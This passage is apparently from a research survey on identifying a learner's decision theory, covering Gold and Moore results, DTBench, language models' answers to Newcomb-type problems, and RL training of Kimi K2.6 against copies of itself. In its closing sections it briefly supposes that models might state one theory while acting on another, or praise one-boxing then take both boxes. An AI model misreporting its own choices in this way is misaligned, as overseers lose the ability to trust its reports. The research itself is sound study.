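For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in another. For example, the second machine could be a copy of the first with a counter that changes its behavior after the experiment ends. The counter takes extra states, so the argument fails if the experimenter knows a limit on how many states the machine has. If two machines with at most n states each ever respond differently to the same inputs, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. An experimenter with enough identical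 copies could try every sequence of that length and then predict the machine's response to input sequences of any length. Even these tests would not show how the machine works inside, because machines that work differently can give the same outputs for every input sequence.

For a learner, the inputs are problems and rewards, and the state is everything it has stored, including the seed of any random number generator. Moore's first result then implies that no finite experiment can prove that a learner of unknown size will always choose as CDT recommends. His second result implies that such a proof is possible in principle if we know a limit on the learner's memory, but the number of tests grows very quickly with the number of states. A ten-state machine with two possible inputs requires 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sequences. A Q-learner that stores two Q-values as 32-bit numbers can be in up to 2⁶⁴ states,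 or about 18 quintillion, so nobody could run even one sequence as long as the general method requires. Knowing that the program is a Q-learner would help much more than knowing its memory limit, since its behavior would then follow from a few numbers.

### Being right without knowing it

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) uses a weaker standard, which is whether someone who keeps receiving data will eventually settle on the correct hypothesis. Gold was studying how a child could learn a language from its sentences, but we can replace the child with an observer and the language with a learner's decision rule. The observer makes a new guess after each of the learner's choices, and identifies the rule *in the limit* if, from some point on, every guess is the same and correct.

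*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) describes a method called identification by enumeration. The observer puts the possible rules in a numbered list, which may be infinite, and always guesses the first one that fits all the choices so far. Suppose that the learner's rule is on the list and that every problem eventually comes up. Only finitely many rules come before the correct one, and each of them either behaves identically or eventually conflicts with one of the learner's choices. The observer therefore ends up with a rule that correctly predicts the learner's choice in every problem. If the list begins with CDT and the learner follows CDT, the first guess is right. But the observer can never be sure that the search is over, because a rule that differs from CDT only in some future problem would also fit the choices so far.

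Gold's best-known theorem concerns one-sided data, which can prevent even this kind of success. Suppose an observer hears about problems in which a learner departed from CDT, as someone who collects reports of surprising behavior might, but never hears where it conformed. Number the problems 1, 2, 3 and so on. One possible learner departs only in problem 1, another only in problems 1 and 2, and so on, and one more departs in every problem. No method of guessing can identify all of these learners in the limit. Johnson's version of the proof constructs reports that defeat any given method:

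1. Report departures in problem 1, again and again, until the observer guesses that the learner departs only there.
2. Add problem 2 to the reports until the observer guesses that the learner departs only in problems 1 and 2. Continue in this way with problem 3 and the rest.
3. If the observer keeps changing the guess forever, the reports eventually cover every problem. They are then accurate reports about the learner that departs everywhere, which the observer never settled on.
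4. If the observer never makes the guess that some stage is waiting for, the reports stay at that stage forever. They are then accurate reports about a learner that departs only in those problems, which the observer has failed to identify.

Johnson points out that the theorem applies to every guesser, although many cognitive scientists have misread it as applying only to guessers that are unbiased or have unlimited memory. An observer who prefers simple hypotheses is still a guesser, so the same construction works against them too. The observer needs either reports of conforming choices as well or a reason to rule out some of the possible learners.

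Having many hypotheses does not necessarily make it hard to identify the right one. Johnson notes that even an infinite class of languages is trivial to learn if no two share a sentence. Some decision problems come close to this. In the problem where a learner picks a number and an accurate predictor pays a bonus for high forecasts, CDT recommends 50 and EDT recommends 55. A weighted average of the two theories, with weight w on EDT, recommends 50 + 5w. Infinitely many weights are possible, but if we know the learner uses one of these averages, a single error-free choice of 52 shows that w is 0.4.

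### Whether simplicity can select a theory

CDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem is more complicated than plain CDT, so an observer might prefer plain CDT until some choice contradicts it. Complexity here is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the rule. If each extra bit of length halves a rule's initial probability, a particular exception that takes 20 bits to describe makes a rule about a million times less probable. But there may be up to a million exceptions of that length, so the chance that the learner has *some* exception need not be small.

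A program's length also depends on the programming language. If a language had a built-in command for "CDT except in Newcomb's problem", plain CDT could need the longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their results hold only for "reasonable" languages, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Even so, simplicity is a sensible guide to choices that the observer has not yet seen, unless training gave the learner a reason to acquire an exception. It works much less well for explaining choices that the observer already knows. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an explanation of a known policy pairs a planner with a reward function. Three uninformative explanations are always available:

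- a planner that ignores rewards and always returns this policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three explanations on the list are about as simple as any explanation can be. Running a correct explanation's planner on its reward function recovers the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. These three add only a few lines to the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to an explanation's length. So the explanation that an agent wants money and is good at getting it is about as simple as the explanation that it hates money and always chooses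 what it likes least.

The second explanation makes it hardest to identify a decision theory, because a learner that values only doing what it in fact does would make the same choices under CDT, EDT or FDT. An observer who has established that the learner wants money can reject this explanation, but only because they know what the learner values. Simplicity does not favor one theory over the others.

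Other measures of simplicity do not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the result still holds if we also count a program's running time, although for the second and third explanations the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations, but others that divide the policy between the two would probably remain.

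They also argue that a reasonable explanation of human behavior is far from the simplest, because it has to specify many biases. This part is a conjecture, and it may not apply to a short program with a clear goal. But even a short correct explanation of such a program would be only about as simple as the uninformative ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how opposite goals can lead to the same choice. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we can assume that she then acts sensibly to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that observers cannot infer them from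 behavior alone.

### Tests that change the learner

The calculations so far assume that the learner uses the same rule throughout. But a learner changes in response to rewards, so a test that pays it is also training. Consider a Q-learner in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor foresees each action, so that one box pays 10 and two boxes pay 5. The learner always takes the action with the higher Q-value, and each reward moves that Q-value halfway toward the amount received. Suppose its Q-values start at 6 for two boxes and 5.2 for one:

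| Test | Q-value, two boxes | Q-value, one box | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.2 | Two boxes | 5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | Two boxes | 5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.2 | Two boxes | 5 |
| 4 | 5.125 | 5.2 | One box | 10 |
| 5 | 5.125 | 7.6 | One box | 10 |

The learner takes two boxes in the first three tests, then its policy changes and it takes one box in the next seven. With a 10% error rate, the earlier formula would favor EDT over CDT by 9⁷/9³, which is again 6,561 to 1. The formula would count the three two-box choices as mistakes, but they followed the learner's policy at the time.

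The observer could instead freeze a copy of the learner before the first test by setting its learning rate to zero. The copy would take two boxes all ten times, and the formula would favor CDT by about 3.5 billion to 1. That figure is also wrong, because the copy compares the same two numbers every time, so the last nine choices add no evidence. Even the first choice may reflect little more than the copy's initial Q-values, since it has learned nothing from this problem.

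Frozen tests measure a learner's policy at one moment, while continuing tests measure how its algorithm changes that policy. To study the algorithm, an observer could save copies of the learner at several stages of training and run frozen tests on each. Here the copies saved before each of the first three tests would take two boxes, and later copies would take one box.

Withholding the money does not necessarily stop the learner from updating. If this Q-learner treats a missing payment as a reward of zero, its Q-value for two boxes falls from 6 to 3 after the first test, and it takes one box in the second. Its Q-value for one box then falls to 2.6, and it goes back to two boxes. It keeps alternating, and an observer might conclude that it was choosing at random. A language model with fixed weights can also change its answers if earlier tests remain in its input, so each test should start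 in a new conversation.

Copies may be unavailable, for instance if the learner is a physical robot or a service that keeps updating. Moore described a machine where, for any two states, some experiment reveals which one the machine started in. But no experiment on a single copy can always identify the starting state from the full set, because the first input destroys information the observer would need later. A rewarded test can likewise change a learner before the observer has identified its original policy.

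### Checking whether choices are consistent

An observer can also test whether a learner's choices are consistent with some fixed goal, without first listing the possible goals. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three such checks for AI systems, none of which requires the observer to know the right answers. They test whether a system's stated probabilities are consistent with one another, whether its purchases could maximize some utility function, and whether its investments under uncertainty could maximize expected utility for some beliefs.

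The check on purchases uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a system has $10 to spend on apples and oranges. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left over. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases.

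If the system had bought 4 apples and 3 oranges at the first prices, and 3 apples and 4 oranges at the second, each basket would have cost $11 when it chose the other, so these purchases would pass. Afriat's theorem then guarantees that some utility function explains them, but many do, and they rank baskets that the system has not yet had to choose between differently. As Andrews emphasizes, a system that passes is consistent with some well-defined objective, but that objective could be terrible. Further analysis of the same purchases could not show that the system fails this standard of rationality, but its next purchase might.

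The investment check is closer to decision theory, because it tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function explain all of a system's investments. Andrews found no published tests of this kind on language models. In an ordinary market, where the outcome does not depend on the learner's policy, CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same investments, so a learner following any of the three could pass.

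A predictor can make the theories give different results. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if event A happens costs $1.50, and one that pays $1 if A does not happen costs $1. The predictor makes A happen with probability 0.99 if it forecasts that the learner will spend everything on A, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. An EDT learner that wants only money spends everything on A, because each dollar returns 0.99/1.5 = $0.66 on average, compared with $0.50 for the other ticket. In a second round, the experimenter swaps the prices and reverses the predictor's rule to favor betting against A, so the EDT learner spends everything against A.

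The learner has bought the more expensive ticket both times. If it is risk-neutral or risk-averse, no single probability for A can justify both purchases, so it fails the check even though it followed EDT correctly in each round. A CDT learner that expected a coin toss in both rounds would buy the cheaper ticket each time and pass.

Andrews also suggests using the size of a system's violations as a penalty during training. This could let developers make the system's choices more consistent without specifying its objective. But passing the tests after such training would be weaker evidence of how the learner chose before training, and it would still not show which objective or decision theory the learner follows.

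## Tests of decision theory on language models

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can discuss decision theory as well as act. An experimenter can ask it which theory it endorses, ask what it would do in an imaginary problem, or give it a choice with real consequences. These tests may give different results, just as a philosopher who defends CDT in print might take only one box in a real Newcomb's problem. Most of the evidence so far consists of answers to questions, usually from models whose weights no longer change, so it reflects the policy that training produced. An experiment on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 shows how further training can change the answers.

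### Asking many models about Newcomb's problem

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from 2025, reports how nine models answered the question "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" with web search turned off. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small at first declined to answer and chose only when told it had to.

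EDT and FDT both fit these answers, and the models' stated reasons do not show which fits better. Qwen3 cited EDT by name, while Claude Sonnet 4 compared the problem to playing against a perfect copy of itself. None of the nine models mentioned FDT.

The models may also have repeated opinions from their training text. The blog post cites a 2020 survey in which 39% of philosophers favored two boxes and 31% favored one. Among decision theorists, 73% favored two boxes. But on LessWrong, an internet forum where Yudkowsky's views are influential, 63% favored one box in 2013 and 7% favored two. A model trained mostly on forum discussions might therefore take one box without comparing any payoffs, and one trained mostly on philosophy papers might take two.

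*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports only one answer from each of nine models. A single answer may not be representative, since a commenter had asked DeepSeek-R1 twice whether a priori knowledge exists and got opposite answers. Nine matching answers are still good evidence that these models lean toward one box as a group, because nine independent coin tosses would all favor one box only 1 time in 512. They are much weaker evidence of how often any particular model would choose one box.

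In an informal follow-up in early 2026, seven newer models were asked for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, with a confidence for each. The models were ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. All seven took one box and gave the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. These answers are consistent even with CDT, because a thirder who suspects that it is the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

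The follow-up then reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Gemini kept to one box but became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are now:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

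EDT and FDT therefore recommend two boxes, as CDT does, unless the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. The models that switched were no less principled than those that did not. Claude kept to one box because it assumed the predictor was reliable enough that one box would pay $1,001 and two would pay $1,000, and EDT recommends one box on that assumption. Grok's choice is harder to explain, because it calculated nearly the same expected payoffs as DeepSeek, about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, and still took one box. None of the three theories recommends this to a chooser that accepts those figures and wants the money, so Grok may have just kept to the familiar answer.

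All the models except Qwen, which again declined, also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, though Kimi had little confidence in this. One-boxing and smoking together match FDT. They also match EDT if the model accepts the tickle defense. Some further problems would do more to separate the explanations:

| Follow-up problem | EDT | FDT | Repeating a familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
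| Two transparent boxes, the second one full | Two boxes | One box | Whichever answer the training text favored |
| Opaque prize of $1,001, predictor 99% accurate | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| An unfamiliar story with the structure and stakes of Newcomb's problem | The equivalent of one box | The equivalent of one box | No consistent choice |

An experimenter should also paraphrase each problem without changing its odds or payoffs. If the answer changes, the model is responding to the wording, and none of the three columns describes it well.

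A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("Decision-theoretic behavior of large language models in Newcomb-type problems"), uses an algorithm to generate such variations by changing the class of problem, subject matter, payoff structure and numbers. The algorithm produced 64 problems, and 15 models gave 5,760 responses to them, an average of six per model for each problem. On average, the models supported EDT 84.07% of the time. This is hard to explain as repetition of one memorized answer, although a model might recognize the same puzzle in many stories.

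The thesis also tested whether the models understood the theories. They scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about CDT, which makes their preference for EDT harder to interpret. A model that always picked the action associated with the best outcome, whatever the question asked, would do well on the EDT questions and badly on the CDT ones. It would also seem to prefer EDT, although it didn't understand CDT. One way to check would be to count a model's preference only in problems where it can correctly say what CDT recommends.

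### DTBench

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) tests whether a model can identify what the theories recommend and, separately, which recommendations it favors. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have agreed answers, for instance about what CDT would recommend in a certain scenario. The other 130 test attitudes, for example by asking what the model itself would do. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the great majority of the questions, and Emery Cooper, another decision theorist, checked the answers.

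An answer to an attitude question may count as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Many of these questions do not name any theory. For example, a question might be whether to vote in an election, and the scoring could treat voting as the EDT answer because a person's decision to vote is evidence that similar people will vote too.

When Oesterheld and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, they found that models with higher capability scores agreed with EDT more often, as did models that did better on general tests. A model's overall capability still predicted its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood each scenario, which they did by comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. They ran this test because all models might lean toward EDT equally, with the more capable ones agreeing with it more often only because they are better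 at working out which answer it recommends.

Models have since learned to answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, while random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI. Ignorance of CDT might explain the results of the Latvian thesis, but it is a poor explanation for how a model with that score answers the attitude questions.

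The link between capability and attitude persisted in 2026, when the benchmark's developers found a correlation of 0.97 between capability and rejection of CDT's answers among Anthropic's models, about 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 among all models. For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicted attitudes as well as capability did. The cause could therefore be anything that changed steadily from one release to the next, such as better reasoning, more training on forum discussions of decision theory, or more training in which copies of a model work together.

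DTBench provides little evidence about whether these models favor EDT or FDT. Its developers explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, that the two theories almost always agree on the benchmark's questions. Only a few problems, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail, separate EDT from updateless theories like FDT. The benchmark has very few problems like the smoking lesion and does not assume that EDT recommends abstaining in them.

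The review suggests that the trend toward "EDT" answers is really a trend toward some other pattern, which a test of EDT against CDT measures badly. It also relays Yudkowsky's advice to look for answers that match FDT across several problems, such as one-boxing and smoking. The developers' breakdown of Claude Opus 4.7's answers gives this little support. On 17 ordinary attitude questions, the model did not fully agree with EDT:

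| What the question separates | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Neither FDT nor updateless EDT from ordinary EDT | 13 |
| FDT and updateless EDT from ordinary EDT | 2 |
| EDT from FDT, because it mentions EDT by name | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

If the model had followed FDT, it would have had no reason to depart from EDT on the first 13 questions. In one of them, a disguised smoking lesion problem, it chose the equivalent of not smoking, which neither FDT nor EDT with the tickle defense recommends. But EDT and FDT differ on so few of the benchmark's questions that the small number in the second row isn't strong evidence against FDT either. We would need more such questions and a count of how often the model gave FDT's answer to them.

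The developers excluded another 16 partly non-EDT responses from this count because the questions also measure things other than decision theory. One question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a learning program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which the benchmark scores as a CDT answer. But an EDT supporter could also answer "No" if they thought the matter too unimportant to require a warning.

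Asking models directly which decision theory they endorse gives yet another result. Claude Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct decision theory in all 100 of their answers. Yet in a separate test, a Claude Fable model took two boxes in Newcomb's problem, contrary to FDT. It switched to one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think, so its answer to the hypothetical problem seems to have depended partly on whose opinion it thought relevant.

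A commenter on the research note suspects that models say what they expect the user to want to hear. People who bring up FDT usually favor it, so merely mentioning the theory may invite agreement. An experimenter could test this by having the user express support for different theories, or by describing problems that separate FDT from EDT without naming either.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself

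The research note describes an experiment in which further training changed a model's views. Its researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title) on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself, with the same weights and the same prompt. Kimi's payoffs in the basic version were:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | +1 | −1 |
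| Kimi defects | +2 | 0 |

The researchers wrote 32 prompts. In one, two market vendors decide whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each copy names an animal, and the animal's first letter determines whether that copy has cooperated. In half the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

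At each training step, Kimi produced a group of 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers graded each response by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to the difference between its grade and the group's average. Training lasted 70 steps, for a total of 35,840 responses.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 responses cooperate and 4 defect. With the basic payoffs, the grades are:

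- a cooperating response meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47
- a defecting response meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

The group's average is 0.75. Cooperators score 0.28 below it and defectors 0.85 above it, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. The same thing happens in any group that contains both kinds of response. If all 16 responses cooperate, each gets a grade of 1, and if all 16 defect, each gets 0. In both cases every grade equals the group's average, so there is nothing to reinforce. The method never compares these two groups with each other, so the higher grade for universal cooperation has no effect on training.

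The same omission makes policy gradient take two boxes in the Newcomb bandit. If Kimi cooperates with probability p, its average score with the basic payoffs is p, yet training pushes p down. Kimi's average score fell during training. With the basic payoffs, rewarding each pair of copies for their combined points would have pushed p up, because two cooperators earn 2 points together, a mixed pair earns 1 and two defectors earn 0.

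Kimi predictably learned to defect. More interestingly, its answers about decision theory also changed. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times for the correct decision theory, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from "EDT only" to "CDT only", and 2 moved the other way. If answers were equally likely to move in either direction, the chance of at least 24 of the 26 moving toward CDT would be about 1 in 190,000.

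Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which both players do best by cooperating, but only if both do so) and 3 were abstract. Training therefore affected Kimi's answers beyond the kind of game it was trained on. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the change probably doesn't reflect a general loss of understanding.

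### Whether Kimi learned CDT

Defecting in these games does not show that Kimi follows CDT, because EDT may recommend it too. Let a be the probability that the copy cooperates if Kimi does, and b the probability that it cooperates if Kimi defects. With the basic payoffs, cooperating is worth 2a − 1 and defecting is worth 2b. EDT therefore recommends cooperating only if a − b is greater than 1/2, and whether it is depends on what Kimi believes about its own policy:

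| What Kimi believes about its chance of cooperating | a − b | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the exact figure | 0 | Defect |
| Every figure from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1/3 | Defect |
| The figure is either 0 or 1 | 1 | Cooperate |

In comments on the research note, people sympathetic to FDT say it would probably recommend defection in this setting too. That depends on what counts as Kimi's decision. If Kimi chooses a single probability p of cooperating for both copies, FDT recommends always cooperating with the basic payoffs. With the 10-point temptation, the average score is 9p − 8p², so FDT recommends cooperating only about 56% of the time. But each copy's response is a separate random draw. If Kimi's decision is only the result of its own draw, changing it doesn't change the copy's choice, and defecting earns more.

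The grading reinforces the 16 responses by amounts that always add up to zero, so no policy they all share can raise the total. If Kimi's goal is reinforcement, FDT gives it no reason to cooperate. However, the prompts described only the points, not the reinforcement.

Kimi may have come to endorse CDT in particular because it learned to evaluate actions causally and applied this elsewhere. In one published example, Kimi held its price at the start of training because it reasoned that its copy would match whatever it chose. By step 70, it argued that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did. One commenter suggests a second explanation, that CDT is generally associated with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas. A model trained to defect might then become more likely to name CDT without having adopted its method.

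The wording of the question also affected Kimi's answers. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 answers. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that dilemma, however, it said no in all 20 answers both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that it persuaded itself to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. On another question, which mentions that LessWrong users strongly favor one-boxing, training raised the share of answers favoring CDT from 11.8% to 25.4%. A settled belief that CDT is correct should not depend so much on whether the question mentions a forum.

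A slightly different game could test whether Kimi learned CDT or only learned to defect. Suppose the copy sees Kimi's move before choosing and always imitates it. Cooperating then causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends cooperating. A model that had only learned to defect, or to pick the selfish-sounding option, might still defect. XOR blackmail would also help, because CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, while EDT recommends paying. If training made Kimi reason causally, it should refuse more often than before, unless it already refused because it favored FDT.

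### Choices in games

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had models play the prisoner's dilemma instead of asking for their views. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and collected ten choices per model at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, so general kindness is unlikely to explain the cooperation that appeared when they did.

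Six models, including Kimi K2.6 without the extra training, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, as CDT recommends to a selfish player. GPT-4o chose erratically throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. Neither CDT nor EDT explains this pattern unless the model has strange beliefs about what the score means. Each model made ten choices per score, which leaves some uncertainty. A model that cooperated 75% of the time would cooperate ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests.

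The score at which a model switches depends on its beliefs as well as its decision theory. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They usually assumed that it would otherwise defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. With the basic payoffs from the Kimi experiment, an EDT player would cooperate at scores above 50% under the first assumption, but only above 75% under the second. An observer could mistake this difference in beliefs for a difference in how far each player accepts EDT.

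Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the players' written reasoning. Maximizing one's own payoff was important in every model's reasoning, and concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, more of the reasoning appealed to "superrationality", the idea that players who reason alike should choose as if they were choosing for both. These findings are evidence against the explanation that the models followed CDT but cared about the other player. They do not distinguish EDT from FDT, since both can recommend cooperating with a sufficiently similar player.

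Some of the cooperation seems to have been a response to the prompt's wording. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, which EDT gave them no reason to do if they knew the scores were noise. A useful further test would give models the same information about the other player under both descriptions. An EDT player should ignore the change in description. The test would then choose the other player's action by coin toss, and an EDT player should defect.

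Whether a model is discussing a subject or giving practical advice can also affect its answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a test of whether models avoid drawing causal conclusions from evidence that is too weak to support them. Four models were given the same statistical relationship in a request for either academic scrutiny or practical recommendations, with 60 trials per model in each condition. They were substantially less cautious when asked for recommendations. The test did not involve Newcomb's problem, but it suggests that a model that correctly explains the difference between correlation and causation when discussing CDT may still overlook it when giving advice.

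Kundu and colleagues' games come closer to action than a questionnaire does, but the models gained nothing from the points. In Kimi's training, the points did determine how the researchers changed its weights, but Kimi may not have cared about this consequence or known of it when choosing.

An experimenter could build a version of Newcomb's problem with higher stakes by running a copy of the model on the same prompt and using its choice as the prediction. The prize could be something that helps the model with its current task, such as extra computing time. The experimenter would still have to check that the model believed the offer and wanted the prize, and would have to make the model choose by using the resources rather than by describing what it would do. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out that a model facing an unreliable predictor might gain by praising one-boxing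 and then taking both boxes.

Such tests could also help explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Standard reinforcement learning pushes models toward defecting against their copies, and it made Kimi more favorable to CDT. But more capable models have tended to reject CDT's answers on DTBench. One of the benchmark's developers thinks AI companies have not yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. Another commenter suggests that models may have learned to act as CDT recommends while reporting something else, and calls for a benchmark of what they actually choose.

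## Fitting a theory and implementing it

Even if an observer knew what a learner would choose in every possible decision problem, at any stakes, some ties between theories would remain. FDT and updateless EDT agree on every problem that philosophers consider well defined, and a large enough lookup table could match either. Philosophers disagree about whether any further fact could break such a tie.

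### Different beliefs behind the same choices

An older version of this dispute concerns beliefs. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory can also be described as having beliefs that break the laws of probability, if it combines those beliefs with its utilities by a different rule.

For example, suppose a learner that wants money can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $70 if it stays dry. We can describe it as giving rain a probability of 0.4 and multiplying each prize by the probability of winning it. Or we can use the version of Zynda's example in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott 2026), where each belief score is one more than nine times the probability. We would then describe the learner as multiplying each prize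 by its score and subtracting the prize once from the result.

| Description | Belief in rain | Belief in dry weather | Value of rain ticket | Value of dry ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.6 × 70 = 42 |
| Scores | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.6 × 100 − 100 = 360 | 6.4 × 70 − 70 = 378 |

The second pair of values is nine times the first. The same ratio holds for any set of bets, so the two descriptions always predict the same choices. But the scores do not behave like probabilities, because those for rain and dry weather add up to 11, while a certainty scores 10. Zynda concludes that being able to represent an agent as having probabilities does not show that it has them.

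We can construct a similar pair for decision theories. One program calculates EDT's values for Newcomb's problem directly, and gets $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The other starts with CDT's values, which are $500,000 and $501,000 if the program gives the opaque box an even chance of being full. It then adds a "news bonus" to each action, equal to EDT's value minus CDT's. The bonus is $490,000 for one box and −$490,000 for two, so the totals match the first program's. The two programs make the same choice in every problem.

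### The gap between representing and being

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems cannot tell us what is in an agent's mind. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless human teller, but it would still be a machine. In another example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to bring that about, yet he acts to keep her safe. The theorem takes only his preferences as input, so it still assigns him his old beliefs and utilities.

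A programmer could build a learner like this by saving all of a program's choices in a table, making the program act from the table, and then overwriting the beliefs and utilities that produced the choices.

Meacham and Weisberg argue against assuming that the beliefs a theorem assigns are always the agent's real ones. If the assumption is an empirical claim, it needs evidence, and the evidence about people is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer, which is hard to reconcile with maximizing expected utility. If the assumption instead defines "belief", every agent the theorem covers maximizes expected utility by definition, and we learn nothing about how it thinks.

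The evidence about people may not apply to learners, some of which might satisfy the axioms perfectly. But even perfectly consistent preferences could come from a rule other than the theory they fit, as the two programs for Newcomb's problem illustrate. Joyce's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows that an agent's rankings fit a formula, not that the formula produced them. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott defends David Lewis's similar conclusion that an agent's choices radically underdetermine its beliefs and desires.

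### The as-if view and the realist view

On the as-if view, a learner's decision theory is whichever theory best predicts its choices, and if two theories predict them equally well, there is no fact about which one the learner follows. Elliott calls the corresponding view of beliefs "constructivism", which treats preferences as fundamental and probabilities as a way of describing patterns in them.

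The best argument for the as-if view is that decision theories are about what to choose. CDT specifies which box to take, but not whether to calculate the answer or look it up. Anyone who has to deal with a learner, including a predictor, mainly needs to know what the learner will do. With this view, there is also no need to ask which counterfactuals a learner "really" uses, and Oesterheld notes that counterfactuals are untestable.

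The main difficulty with saying that a learner follows a theory whenever its choices fit that theory is that the theory then doesn't explain the choices. Meacham and Weisberg object that saying people should act as if they maximized expected utility only repeats that their preferences should satisfy the axioms. Similarly, if we already know all of a learner's choices, saying that it acts as if it followed causal decision theory only summarizes them. A defender can reply that real observers know only some of the choices, and that a good summary helps them predict the others. But if two learners make the same choices, this view still cannot distinguish one that applies a theory badly from one that applies a different theory well.

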